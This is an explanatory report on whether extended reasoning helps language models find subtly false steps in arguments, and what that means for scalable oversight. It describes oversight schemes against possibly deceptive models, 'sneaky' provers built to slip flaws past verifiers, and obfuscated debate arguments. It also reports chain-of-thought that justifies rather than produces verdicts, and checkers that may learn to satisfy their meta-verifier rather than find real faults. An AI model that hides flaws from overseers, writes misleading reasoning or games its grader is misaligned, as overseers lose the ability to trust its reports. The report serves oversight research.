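# Can extended reasoning help language models detect subtly false sub-claims, and what follows for scalable oversight

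## Reasoning modes, false sub-claims and the oversight problem

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, increasingly check work as well as produce it. A model acting as a checker reads a claim or a solution and judges whether it is correct. In direct answering, the checker gives its verdict immediately. In extended reasoning, which vendors usually call a thinking mode, it writes a long working text before giving its verdict. Several plans for supervising advanced AI depend on how well checkers find errors, so it matters to those plans whether extended reasoning helps.

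A sub-claim is an intermediate statement on which a longer argument, solution or report depends. It is subtly false when it is wrong but plausible enough that a competent reader without specialist knowledge would usually accept it.

### A five-step solution with one false step

A van drives 120 km from a depot to a town at 60 km/h and returns along the same road at 40 km/h. It burns 5 litres of fuel an hour. How much fuel does the round trip take? Suppose a model offers this solution:

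1. The town is 120 km away, so the round trip is 240 km.
2. Each leg makes up half of that distance.
3. The van covers half the distance at 60 km/h and half at 40 km/h, so its average speed is 50 km/h.
4. At 50 km/h, 240 km takes 4.8 hours.
5. At 5 litres an hour, the van burns 4.8 × 5 = 24 litres.

Step 3 is false. The van spends two hours on the way out and three on the way back, so the slower speed counts for more, and the true average is 240 / 5 = 48 km/h. The trip takes 5 hours and uses 25 litres. Steps 4 and 5 do correct arithmetic on values that are wrong because of step 3. The final answer is only one litre out, so it doesn't look odd.

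A model giving a direct verdict on this solution writes only "correct" or "flawed, step 3". A model that reasons first might calculate 120 / 60 = 2 hours and 120 / 40 = 3 hours, then add them to get 5 hours. Since the solution gives 4.8, the model would go back through the steps until it reached the average in step 3, and then give its verdict.

That working text can also place an error in the wrong step. The wrong number of hours first appears in step 4, and a checker that notices the mismatch there may blame step 4. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of checking one step at a time, because the first step a checker rejects can come after the step that introduced the error. Today's best models would probably get the van example right either way. The harder cases have the same structure but many more steps, and they arise in fields where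 the reader cannot redo the calculation.

### How models learn to reason at length

Extended reasoning began as a prompting technique. In 2022 researchers found that adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" led models to write out intermediate steps and get more problems right. Developers later trained models to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes and makes the behaviour behind them more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

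For each training question, an early version of the model wrote 16 attempts. A simple program then gave each attempt a reward, *r*, for a correct final answer and for keeping to the required format. The training compared every attempt with the others on the same question:

advantage = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0 (leaving format aside), each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the right attempts more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable. Although nobody showed the model how to reason, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew steadily longer and began to include re-checking and changes of approach, and the word "wait" suddenly became more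 frequent.

The reward in this recipe depends on the model's own final answer. Re-checking emerged because it helped the model solve problems, and training did not reward finding faults in someone else's argument. A checker built this way relies on the skill carrying over from solving problems to finding those faults. Such rewards are still in common use, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

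### Switches, effort levels and budgets

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the controls over reasoning into three types. A switch turns thinking on or off. An effort setting offers a few levels, such as low, medium and high. A budget sets a number of tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. A single model can use several methods to offer different levels of reasoning. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a non-thinking mode and two thinking modes, the stronger of which also adds a special instruction to the prompt.

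The strongest models increasingly do not let users turn reasoning off. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to turn thinking off. Claude Sonnet 5 accepts it, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 accept it unless the effort setting is above high. OpenAI offers effort levels from "none" to "max", but GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models do not accept "none". Experimenters can compare more reasoning with less on models that always reason, but they cannot compare reasoning with no reasoning. Outsiders also cannot read the full reasoning text, because neither company releases it through its developer interface.

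A higher limit does not guarantee more reasoning, either. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the token budget as a target that the model may stop well short of, and the company's newer models no longer accept one. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) found no real difference in how much Claude Opus 5 reasoned with budgets of 32,000 and 4,000 tokens per request. The model used a median of 420 thinking tokens per turn under the large budget and 387 under the small one.

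Turning off a model's thinking mode does not ensure that it answers directly. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined the visible text that six models wrote before their answers. With its thinking mode disabled, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. On such questions, a strict instruction to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers from near zero to roughly 40% across five models, and lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. Models came closest to answering directly on yes-or-no questions. Asking a checker only "correct or flawed?" is therefore more likely to allow a clean comparison between reasoning and direct answering than asking it to describe the error.

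### Why oversight plans need a fault-finder

Scalable oversight means supervising AI whose work its overseers cannot fully check themselves. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026), a collection of solutions in which experts have marked errors, notes that most scalable oversight methods aim to help a judge identify errors in arguments from models that may be deceptive. The judge may be a person or a trusted model. Three proposals dominate the literature.

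In critique, a model comments on possible flaws in AI output, and a human or AI evaluator reads the comments alongside the output. In a longer version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) cite a 2022 experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they saw such comments than they found unaided. If the model misses a false step, its comments don't help the evaluator find it.

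In debate, two AI systems argue over a claim before a weaker judge. The method relies on the hypothesis that false statements are easier to refute than to defend, which would give the honest side an advantage. The honest side loses that advantage if it cannot find the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, for example, the debaters may know that there is a flaw, but neither can feasibly locate it and show it to the judge.

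A prover-verifier game pairs a powerful but untrusted prover with a weaker but trusted verifier. The prover writes a solution and its justification, and the verifier decides whether to accept them. In a 2024 version, researchers rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions and a "sneaky" prover for flawed ones, while the verifier learned to tell the two apart. The sneaky prover chooses its false steps to get past the verifier.

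Each proposal becomes harder to carry out as the supervised system improves. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both to write solutions and to check them. Although the checkers wrote out some reasoning before each verdict, they rejected fewer of the wrong solutions when a stronger model had written them.

### Counting catches and false alarms

A checker can accept false claims or reject true ones, so describing its quality takes two numbers. The catch rate is the share of false claims it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of true claims it flags.

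In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) report a case where the second number changes the conclusion. They gave models worked solutions to simple equations such as 4*x* + 7 = 2*x* − 5. Some solutions were sound, and others contained one planted error that led to a wrong answer. One set followed the textbook method, and another took valid detours, such as doubling both sides before collecting terms. The counts below are calculated from their percentages for GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model from OpenAI, on the solutions with detours.

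| | Checker flags it | Checker accepts it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed solutions | 258 | 102 | 360 |
| Sound solutions | 272 | 88 | 360 |

The model's catch rate was 72% (258 / 360) and its false alarm rate was 76% (272 / 360). Because it flagged sound solutions slightly more often than flawed ones, a "flawed" verdict was no evidence of a flaw. On the textbook solutions, the same model had a catch rate of 98% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It seems to have treated unfamiliar steps as wrong.

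Published figures are hard to compare because authors differ on which class they call "positive". Zhou and colleagues define a true positive as a correct solution that the checker accepts, so the catch rate is their true negative rate and the false alarm rate is one minus their true positive rate. Recchia and colleagues also count correct solutions as positive, but they report F1, a score that combines the share of items labelled positive that are positive with the share of positive items that the checker found.

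An F1 score can nearly double depending on which class counts as positive. In the table above, F1 is 0.32 when sound solutions are the positive class and 0.58 when flawed ones are. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, use "F1" for a different quantity, an average of accuracy on sound solutions and accuracy at naming the first wrong step in flawed ones. By that measure, the same checker scores about 0.24. From here on, results appear as catch rates and false alarm rates wherever the published numbers allow the conversion.

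### Solving, judging and locating

The claim that reasoning "helps" can mean that a model gets better at solving problems, at judging others' solutions, or at locating the false step in a solution. In the van example, the corresponding answers are "25 litres", "flawed" and "step 3".

Solving has the most evidence behind it, and even there the benefit varies widely. Ning and colleagues ran six models on five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems, with these average results:

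| Model | Accuracy, little or no thinking | Accuracy, full thinking | Tokens per answer, little or no thinking | Tokens per answer, full thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-OSS-36B | 27.0% | 51.5% | 915 | 13,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 24.5% | 36.4% | 800 | 19,700 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 67.4% | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 72.3% | 73.9% | 2,400 | 8,900 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.4% | 40.9% | 5,500 | 16,400 |
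| Qwen3.5-2B | 18.7% | 11.8% | 14,000 | 26,600 |

The two models with large gains are the two that wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens in the low condition. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 14,000 tokens per answer with thinking supposedly off, so its row compares long answers with longer ones. Some of the differences in the table may therefore be small because the settings differed too little, which would make them weak evidence about the value of reasoning. More recent models still gain from extra effort. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites DeepSeek's figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting went from 25 to 100, with about 2.5 times the output.

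Models that are better at solving problems might also be better at checking solutions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-5 solve mathematics problems and, separately, find the first wrong step in solutions to the same problems. The models' accuracy at finding the wrong step was 34 to 46 percentage points higher on problems they had solved correctly than on those they had not. Part of that gap may arise because easier problems are easier both to solve and to check. Solving a problem was also far from a guarantee of finding the error, and GPT-4 sometimes solved a problem but blamed the wrong step in the solution it was checking.

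Models can also recognize that a solution is flawed without locating the error. In the experiment with detours, GPT-OSS 20B flagged 72% of the flawed solutions but named the right step in only 23% of them. Recchia and colleagues found a similar gap on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling correct solutions from flawed ones but worse than both at identifying the error. Researchers can distinguish the two abilities by scoring them separately. *FaithSieve* (2026), for instance, reports binary accuracy for the verdict on a proof and exact accuracy for the verdict together with the first wrong step.

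The difference matters in practice for oversight. A checker that answers "flawed, step 4" about the van has given the right verdict, but an overseer who checks that step will recompute 240 / 50, get 4.8, and may well conclude that the solution was sound.

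## What a model does when it reasons before judging a claim

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it reads or writes. If it judges a claim without writing out its reasoning first, it has to rely on what it worked out while reading the claim. Writing out its reasoning gives it more computation and lets it record intermediate results and use them later. It can then run checks that are too long to complete when it answers immediately.

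### Five ways to test a claim

The simplest test is to derive the claim again from the steps before it. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a checker that works this way. It receives the whole solution but is told to judge each step only by whether it follows from the problem and the earlier steps. Re-derivation can expose wrong arithmetic, invalid algebra and conclusions that do not follow, if the step is specific enough to redo. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests whether models detect altered steps in a chain of reasoning, found a pattern consistent with this in OpenAI's o4-mini. The altered steps it caught tended to contain fractions, roots and equalities, while those it missed tended to contain procedural words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute". Its reasoning about the missed steps tended to approve them without explanation, with phrases such as "a valid next step".

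A checker can also solve the whole problem itself and compare answers. For the van in the previous section, it would get 25 litres where the solution gives 24. This exposes any error that changes the final answer, however reasonable each step looks, but it doesn't show which step is wrong. It works only if the checker can solve the problem without making the same mistake. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that better solvers were generally more accurate checkers. Better solvers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer, but only when it came from themselves or from a model in the same family. Some prompts for checkers rule out this method. One in *AgentV-RL* (2026) prohibits writing a new solution and lists local checks, such as whether a theorem's conditions hold.

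Claims that state a general rule are easier to test, because one counterexample refutes them. Step 3 of the van solution assumes that the average speed over two equal distances is the midpoint of the two speeds. If the van returned at 1 km/h, the midpoint would be 30.5 km/h and the round trip would take about 8 hours, but the return leg alone would take 120 hours. The checker has to think of a case where the rule fails, and passing a few cases does not prove the rule. A model can test a proposed answer in a similar way, by putting it back into the question and seeing whether it meets the conditions. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) gives a model a candidate answer, which may be random, and asks it to check that answer before solving the problem.

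Comparing a step with earlier ones exposes contradictions, dropped conditions and conclusions that rest on a false premise. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has the checker first list the earlier statements that each step depends on. The checker then separates native errors, where the step itself is wrong, from accumulation errors, where valid reasoning starts from a false premise. Step 3 of the van solution is a native error, and steps 4 and 5 are accumulation errors. A checker that makes this distinction is less likely to blame step 4. The method depends on listing the right premises, and it cannot expose a false premise that is consistent with the rest of the solution.

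To judge claims about the world, a model needs to remember facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in its original context, and as recalled only if the model could also answer differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without thinking. Across models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It helped much less with facts that a model had never stored.

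*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) examined how this recovery works. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning and the right one after listing the kings in order. When the researchers turned thinking off and gave the model only the related facts from its reasoning, it kept most of the benefit. Invented facts reduced accuracy. On one of the two question sets, 71% of answers were right when every recalled fact was true, and 32% when at least one was false. Part of that gap arises because hard questions produce both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Recall may be easier for a model checking a claim than it was for these models, because the checking model reads the claimed fact instead of having to produce it.

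The word "check" in a model's working text is weak evidence that any of these tests found something. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in which models rechecked their own mathematics. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier result. Most of the results were probably right already, so a low rate of corrections is to be expected. Even so, skipping rechecks that seemed unnecessary reduced token use by up to 20% with about the same accuracy.

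### Errors planted in a model's own reasoning

*Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen et al., 2026) looked inside models for the process that detects errors. Models seldom make a mistake and then recover from it unprompted, so the researchers planted mistakes. They had GPT-5 write the start of a solution, ending right after an arithmetic mistake, then placed this text at the start of another model's thinking and let that model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three R1 models, which were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. All four are far smaller than today's leading systems.

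In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The planted text gave the number of eggs she uses as 3 + 4 = 6. The largest R1 model continued from there, found 10 eggs left to sell and concluded that she earns $20. In its final answer, it calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning any mistake.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the R1 models showed this silent recovery in 55–77% of runs, reaching the right final answer after wrong reasoning without openly correcting the error. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of runs. But Qwen3-4B openly corrected itself in 43% of runs on GSM8K and 82% on the harder MATH500. The table gives the share of GSM8K runs that ended in silent recovery, under the basic set-up and three variations.

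| Model | Planted error | Question hidden | Thinking ended right after the error | One "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 12% | 81% | 3% |
| R1-8B | 55% | 41% | 67% | 22% |
| R1-14B | 77% | 62% | 78% | 31% |
| R1-32B | 74% | 67% | 80% | 30% |

The researchers considered two ordinary explanations for the recovery. The models might have memorised the answers, but they also recovered in 49–72% of runs on newly written problems. Or they might have ignored the faulty reasoning and solved the problem again from the question. Hiding the question made recovery less common but did not eliminate it. However, the models could still have recalculated the answer, because the faulty reasoning contained the numbers 3 and 4. A model that writes out its answer step by step could add them and get 7 without detecting the error.

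The evidence for an internal signal comes from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Phan and colleagues compared activations from pairs of runs on the same question. One run had correct reasoning, and the other had a planted error followed by silent recovery. A probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, told the two apart almost perfectly. The average difference between them gave what the researchers call the critique vector:

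*v* = mean(activations in the recovered run − activations in the ordinary run)

This vector corresponds most strongly to words such as "wrongly", "Nope" and "Wait" when translated into the model's vocabulary. The probe might only have picked up the effects of reading faulty text, so a second probe compared runs that recovered with runs that did not, all of which contained planted errors. It scored 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two groups also differ in whether the final answer is right, so the probe may partly reflect that.

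The causal test is more convincing. The researchers added a multiple of the vector to the model's activations while it worked:

new activations = old activations + *α* × *v*

They then asked the models to name the first wrong step in other solutions, from a benchmark called ProcessBench. With *α* = 1, the models located about 5 percentage points more of the errors, and with *α* = −1 they located fewer. Repeating the procedure with the model's internal code for the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. Overall accuracy rose by only about 2 points with *α* = 1, and Qwen3-4B also rejected more sound solutions. A vector built from MATH500 problems had a stronger effect. Subtracting it cut R1-32B's accuracy on the harder ProcessBench problems from 68% to 48%. Something in these models' activations therefore helps them find errors, including errors in text they did not write.

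The researchers tested longer reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. Accuracy on problems with planted errors rose for every model. On GSM8K, the extra reasoning often replaced silent recovery with open correction, which is why the last column of the table is so low. On MATH500, silent recovery became slightly more common instead. Longer reasoning did not fix every error, and adding the critique vector raised accuracy further at every length tested. In the duck problem, the model wrote after "Wait" that something seemed wrong, but it rechecked the later steps using the same 6 eggs and confirmed $20. It corrected the result only in its final answer.

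The model rarely recovered when the errors were its own. When its reasoning contained no planted error but still reached a wrong result, its final answer was right in at most 11% of cases (calculated from the paper's figures). This is probably because the model can easily correct a planted slip such as 3 + 4 = 6, while its own errors come mostly from problems near the limit of its ability. A subtly false claim in a long argument may be more like the model's own errors.

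### How developers train checkers

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models rewarded only for correct final answers often accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious flaws. Developers can train the checking skill itself in several ways.

One method trains a checker on many solutions in which people or models have marked each step as right or wrong. The checker learns to score every step, but it gives no reasons and writes no working in which it could test the step. Generative checkers such as ThinkPRM write a critique of each step before judging it. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) combines solving and checking in one model, which writes a step, a short critique of that step and a verdict of 1 or 0 before moving on to the next step.

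Xu and colleagues first trained a small model on about 5,000 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning to reward a correct final answer, the right format, and a final verdict that correctly judged the answer. The verdict reward changed only the critique text. After this stage, the model caught an average of 43% of its own wrong answers across five benchmarks, up from 11%, while its false alarm rate rose from 1% to 10%. The reward did not directly depend on whether the verdicts on intermediate steps were correct. The critiques did not help the model solve problems. It got 48.4% right with them and 48.5% when told to leave them out.

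A checker that writes reasons can also learn to invent them. In DeepSeekMath-V2, mathematicians scored proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fatal flaws. The checker wrote an analysis of the proof and predicted the score. Provided its format was right, it earned:

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|

Suppose an expert scores a proof 0 because step 7 divides by zero. A checker that predicts 0 but blames a sound argument in step 3 still earns the full reward of 1, so this training doesn't teach it to find the real fault.

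Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to review the checker's analyses. Experts graded a set of analyses on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict those grades. The researchers then multiplied the checker's old reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so a grade of 0 for the invented fault in step 3 now leaves the checker with no reward.

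The average grade of the checker's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting proof scores stayed the same. The analyses became more reliable, but the meta-verifier also awarded those grades, so part of the rise may only reflect the checker learning to satisfy it.

Reviewing a reported fault is easier than finding one, so the team used such reviews to help label new proofs automatically. The checker analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier reviewed every reported fault several times, with a vote across the reviews deciding whether to uphold it. A proof received the lowest score proposed if the vote upheld enough of the analyses that gave that score. It received full marks if no analysis found a genuine fault, and otherwise the team discarded it or sent it to experts. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. It cannot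 catch a fault that every analysis misses, because the meta-verifier reviews only reported faults.

### Does the reasoning produce the verdict or justify it?

All of this assumes that the model's written reasoning helps produce the verdict. The model may instead settle on a verdict while reading the claim, then write an argument for it. A subtly false step looks right at first glance, so such a model would accept it and then defend it at length. These two explanations predict different results in four tests.

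| Test | If the text produces the verdict | If the text justifies an earlier verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Probe the activations before any text | The verdict is hard to predict | The verdict is easy to predict |
| Cut the text short and ask for a verdict | The verdict often changes | The verdict stays the same |
| Plant an error in the text | The verdict follows the error | The verdict ignores the error |
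| Ask about a claim and its opposite | The two verdicts agree with each other | The model may give both the same answer, with different arguments |

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced a version of the second test, which stops a model's reasoning after each sentence and asks for its answer. If the answer doesn't change, it is unclear whether the model relied on its reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stay the same with and without reasoning mostly on questions where the model already leans strongly towards one answer. Sound reasoning would usually lead to that same answer.

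*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) combined early stopping, probes, and a second model that read the reasoning so far and reported whether it had settled on an answer. On MMLU-Redux, where most questions call for recall, the probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer long before its text revealed one. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probes and the text improved together. The difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS 120B showed a smaller contrast, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227. Changes of mind in the text occurred almost entirely in responses where the probes also showed a large shift, which suggests most of them were real.

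Other probe studies disagree, perhaps because they gave models different tasks. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a reasoning model would call an external tool, sometimes before it wrote a word. Altering the activations reversed the decision in 7–79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often then justified the reversed choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that answers could be predicted early and reversed in models without reasoning training. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, early prediction was harder on all but one dataset, and altering the activations had almost no effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that a probe could read a model's decision about whether to intervene before the model wrote anything when thinking was off, but only near the end of the reasoning when thinking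 was on.

The fourth test exposes some clear cases of justification. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied that the Ajay River in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, citing the hemispheres. It also usually denied that the salt flat is south of the river, arguing that the comparison meant little for places so far apart. GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent in this way on 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 1.8% without thinking and 0.04% with a small thinking budget. The researchers caution that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which could cause some of the inconsistency.

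A third possibility is that reasoning helps by adding computation, whatever the text contains. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on one set of factual questions was 20.6% with no reasoning, 26.2% with the filler, and 27.9% with ordinary reasoning. In the silent recoveries in the duck problem and others like it, the answers also differ from the written reasoning. In both cases, the text leaves out part of the process that led to the answer.

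Most of these experiments concern a model's own answers and actions. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) is closer to checking because its models judged summaries. When the researchers changed the labels attached to the material, the judges often wrote explanations that fitted the false label. Asking for structured reasoning reduced the problem. The experiment covered only summaries, and the paper reported no margins of error. The third test would be more direct for a checker of multi-step solutions. Researchers would insert a wrong recalculation into the checker's working text and see whether its verdict changes.

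## Test sets with known false claims, and what counts as finding one

To measure a catch rate, researchers need claims they already know to be false, and they also need to know which step is false if they want to score localisation. These labels are slow to produce. Clinicians who checked medical answers for Recchia and colleagues reported a median of 29 minutes per question.

Researchers get false claims for these test sets by collecting errors that models make on their own, telling a model to insert errors, having experts rewrite flawed solutions so the errors are subtler, or selecting cases that an earlier model got wrong. The method affects how hard the test is and which kinds of checking succeed on it.

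### Where the false claims come from

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains natural errors. Twelve open models attempted mathematics problems from school to Olympiad level, and experts marked the first wrong step in each of 3,400 solutions or marked the solution as sound. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach with stronger models and harder questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult exam questions. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning.

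Natural errors are realistic, but researchers cannot choose how subtle or important they are. Only two of those 24 solutions had a fault in the argument that supported the answer. The rest had errors in side remarks, abandoned approaches, or calculations that did not affect the result. Most natural errors that matter also produce a wrong final answer, so a checker can catch them by solving the problem independently.

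Scores also depend on who made the errors. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RealMath-Eval*, had four models mark 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 answers that models had written in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro's mark differed from the expert's by at least two points on 29% of the students' answers and 13% of the models'. All four models did worse on the students' answers, though DeepSeek-V3.2 did badly on both sets (49% and 43%). On a sample of 50 student answers, a second human marker's marks always differed from the expert's by less than two points. A test made only of model-written errors may therefore overstate how well a checker would handle a person's argument.

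Some researchers avoid expert labelling by having a model continue a solution from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. These labels are noisy because a wrong step can pass if the model corrects it later, and a right step can fail if the model makes a mistake afterwards (*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, 2026). Treating every solution with a right answer as sound is also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of right-answer solutions to school-level problems and 52% of those to the hardest competition problems.

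Researchers who insert an error know where it is. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) used one verified error per flawed solution because natural errors are hard to control. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026), on how models judge security flaws in code, used inserted errors because real errors had no labels. *FLAWS* (2025) had a model alter passages in each research paper so that one of its claims no longer held.

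However, inserted errors may not resemble natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to correct inserted errors. The models learned to correct those errors but not their own. This fits the previous section's finding that models recovered from planted slips far more often than from their own mistakes. The insertion can also go wrong. *RankJudge* (2026), which plants flaws in conversations, has annotators sort the results into clean, ambiguous and noise. A case counts as noise if, for example, the flaw is in the wrong turn or the supposedly better conversation also has a clear flaw.

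Inserted errors can be hard to find. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules in engineering solutions that still reached the right answer. Their automatic numerical checks flagged none of them, and the four models they used as judges labelled at most about a third as errors.

Experts can make errors subtler. For one of their datasets, Recchia and colleagues asked specialists to revise flawed science solutions until a non-expert could easily believe them, even with time to search the internet. This is close to this report's definition of subtly false, but a model may still detect an error written to fool people. The specialists also had to make the first error clear and the final answer wrong, and natural errors often meet neither condition.

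Selecting cases that an earlier model failed is a less laborious way to make a test hard. It makes the test hardest for that model and others like it, so a newer model's lead may partly reflect the selection. It can also select questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Recchia and colleagues selected a medical dataset this way. For 97 of its 319 questions, neither of the two clinicians assigned to the question gave the official answer, and the researchers left those questions out of their main results.

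### How FindTheFlaws works

FindTheFlaws, the collection by Recchia and colleagues, uses all of these methods across five datasets.

| Dataset | Subject | Source of the errors | Who checked them | Solutions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics, science, finance | GPT-4 altered experts' solutions | The researchers | 95 sound, 95 flawed |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | GPT-4 drafted flawed solutions and experts revised most of them | 20 specialists, 17 with PhDs | 191 sound, 191 flawed |
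| Adversarial MedQA | Medical exam questions | GPT-4's own answers, mostly to questions it got wrong | Two clinicians per question | 62 sound, 160 flawed |
| Python650 | Programming | GPT-4 inserted bugs that it then failed to detect | Two programmers per problem | 316 sound, 317 flawed |
| CELS | Law, surgery, Lojban | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 argued for right and wrong answers | Two or three specialists per sentence | 372 arguments |

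One of the Python650 programs should print the heights of the three tallest of ten mountains. The altered version skips any height equal to the one before it, so it prints too few lines when two of the top three tie. It looks reasonable and works on most inputs. The researchers kept only altered programs that failed the original test cases.

CELS has labels for individual sentences, which makes it the closest of the five to a test of sub-claims. Each question has two possible answers, and each model wrote an argument for both. The reviewers included licensed US attorneys, a surgical resident, and a former chair of the committee that defines Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar. They marked any sentence that seemed illogical, untrue or misleading. For surgery and Lojban, a sentence counted as flawed if both reviewers objected, correct if neither did, and ambiguous if only one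 did. For law, which had three reviewers, a sentence counted as flawed if at least two objected. The scores exclude ambiguous sentences, which made up 890 of the 4,843 sentences in the full dataset, or 18%.

That rule makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier, because a subtly false sentence is the kind that one specialist notices and another accepts.

The researchers scored each model in two ways. The verdict score, an F1 score, measures how well the model classified solutions, or sentences in CELS, as correct or flawed. The naming score is the share of flawed items for which the model described the same error as the experts. For GPQA Diamond Plus and Modified TheoremQA, the model had to describe the first error in the solution.

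### What the models scored

The table gives the best model's result on each test, with a comparison where one exists.

| Test | Verdict F1, best model | Verdict F1, human | Error named, best model | Error named, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.937 | 0.548 | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.799 | – | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3 with both solutions) |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.872 | – | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3 with both solutions) |
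| Python650: programs | 0.981 | 0.984 | – | – |
| Python650: arguments about programs | 0.970 | 0.890 | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Python650: right verdict, faulty reasoning | – | – | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| CELS: law | 0.901 | 0.907 | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| CELS: Lojban | 0.903 | 0.921 | 86.6% | 86.7% |
| CELS: surgery | 0.936 | 0.940 | 81.9% | 84.6% |

The models' large lead over doctors in the medical result comes from a comparison that is not entirely fair. It uses a single clinician's judgement on questions the researchers had chosen to be hard. Most of the clinicians were trained in Britain, but the exam is American. Those who labelled the data agreed with the official answers only 51–59% of the time. The naming score also compares each explanation with one annotator's description, so a clinician who pointed out a different real problem would get no credit.

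The lowest naming score, 40.1%, is on arguments that reach the right verdict on a program by faulty reasoning, so working out whether the program is correct doesn't help a checker find the flaw. People scored even lower, and in most cases only one of the two annotators had noticed a flaw at all. The low scores therefore reflect both the difficulty of the task and uncertain labels.

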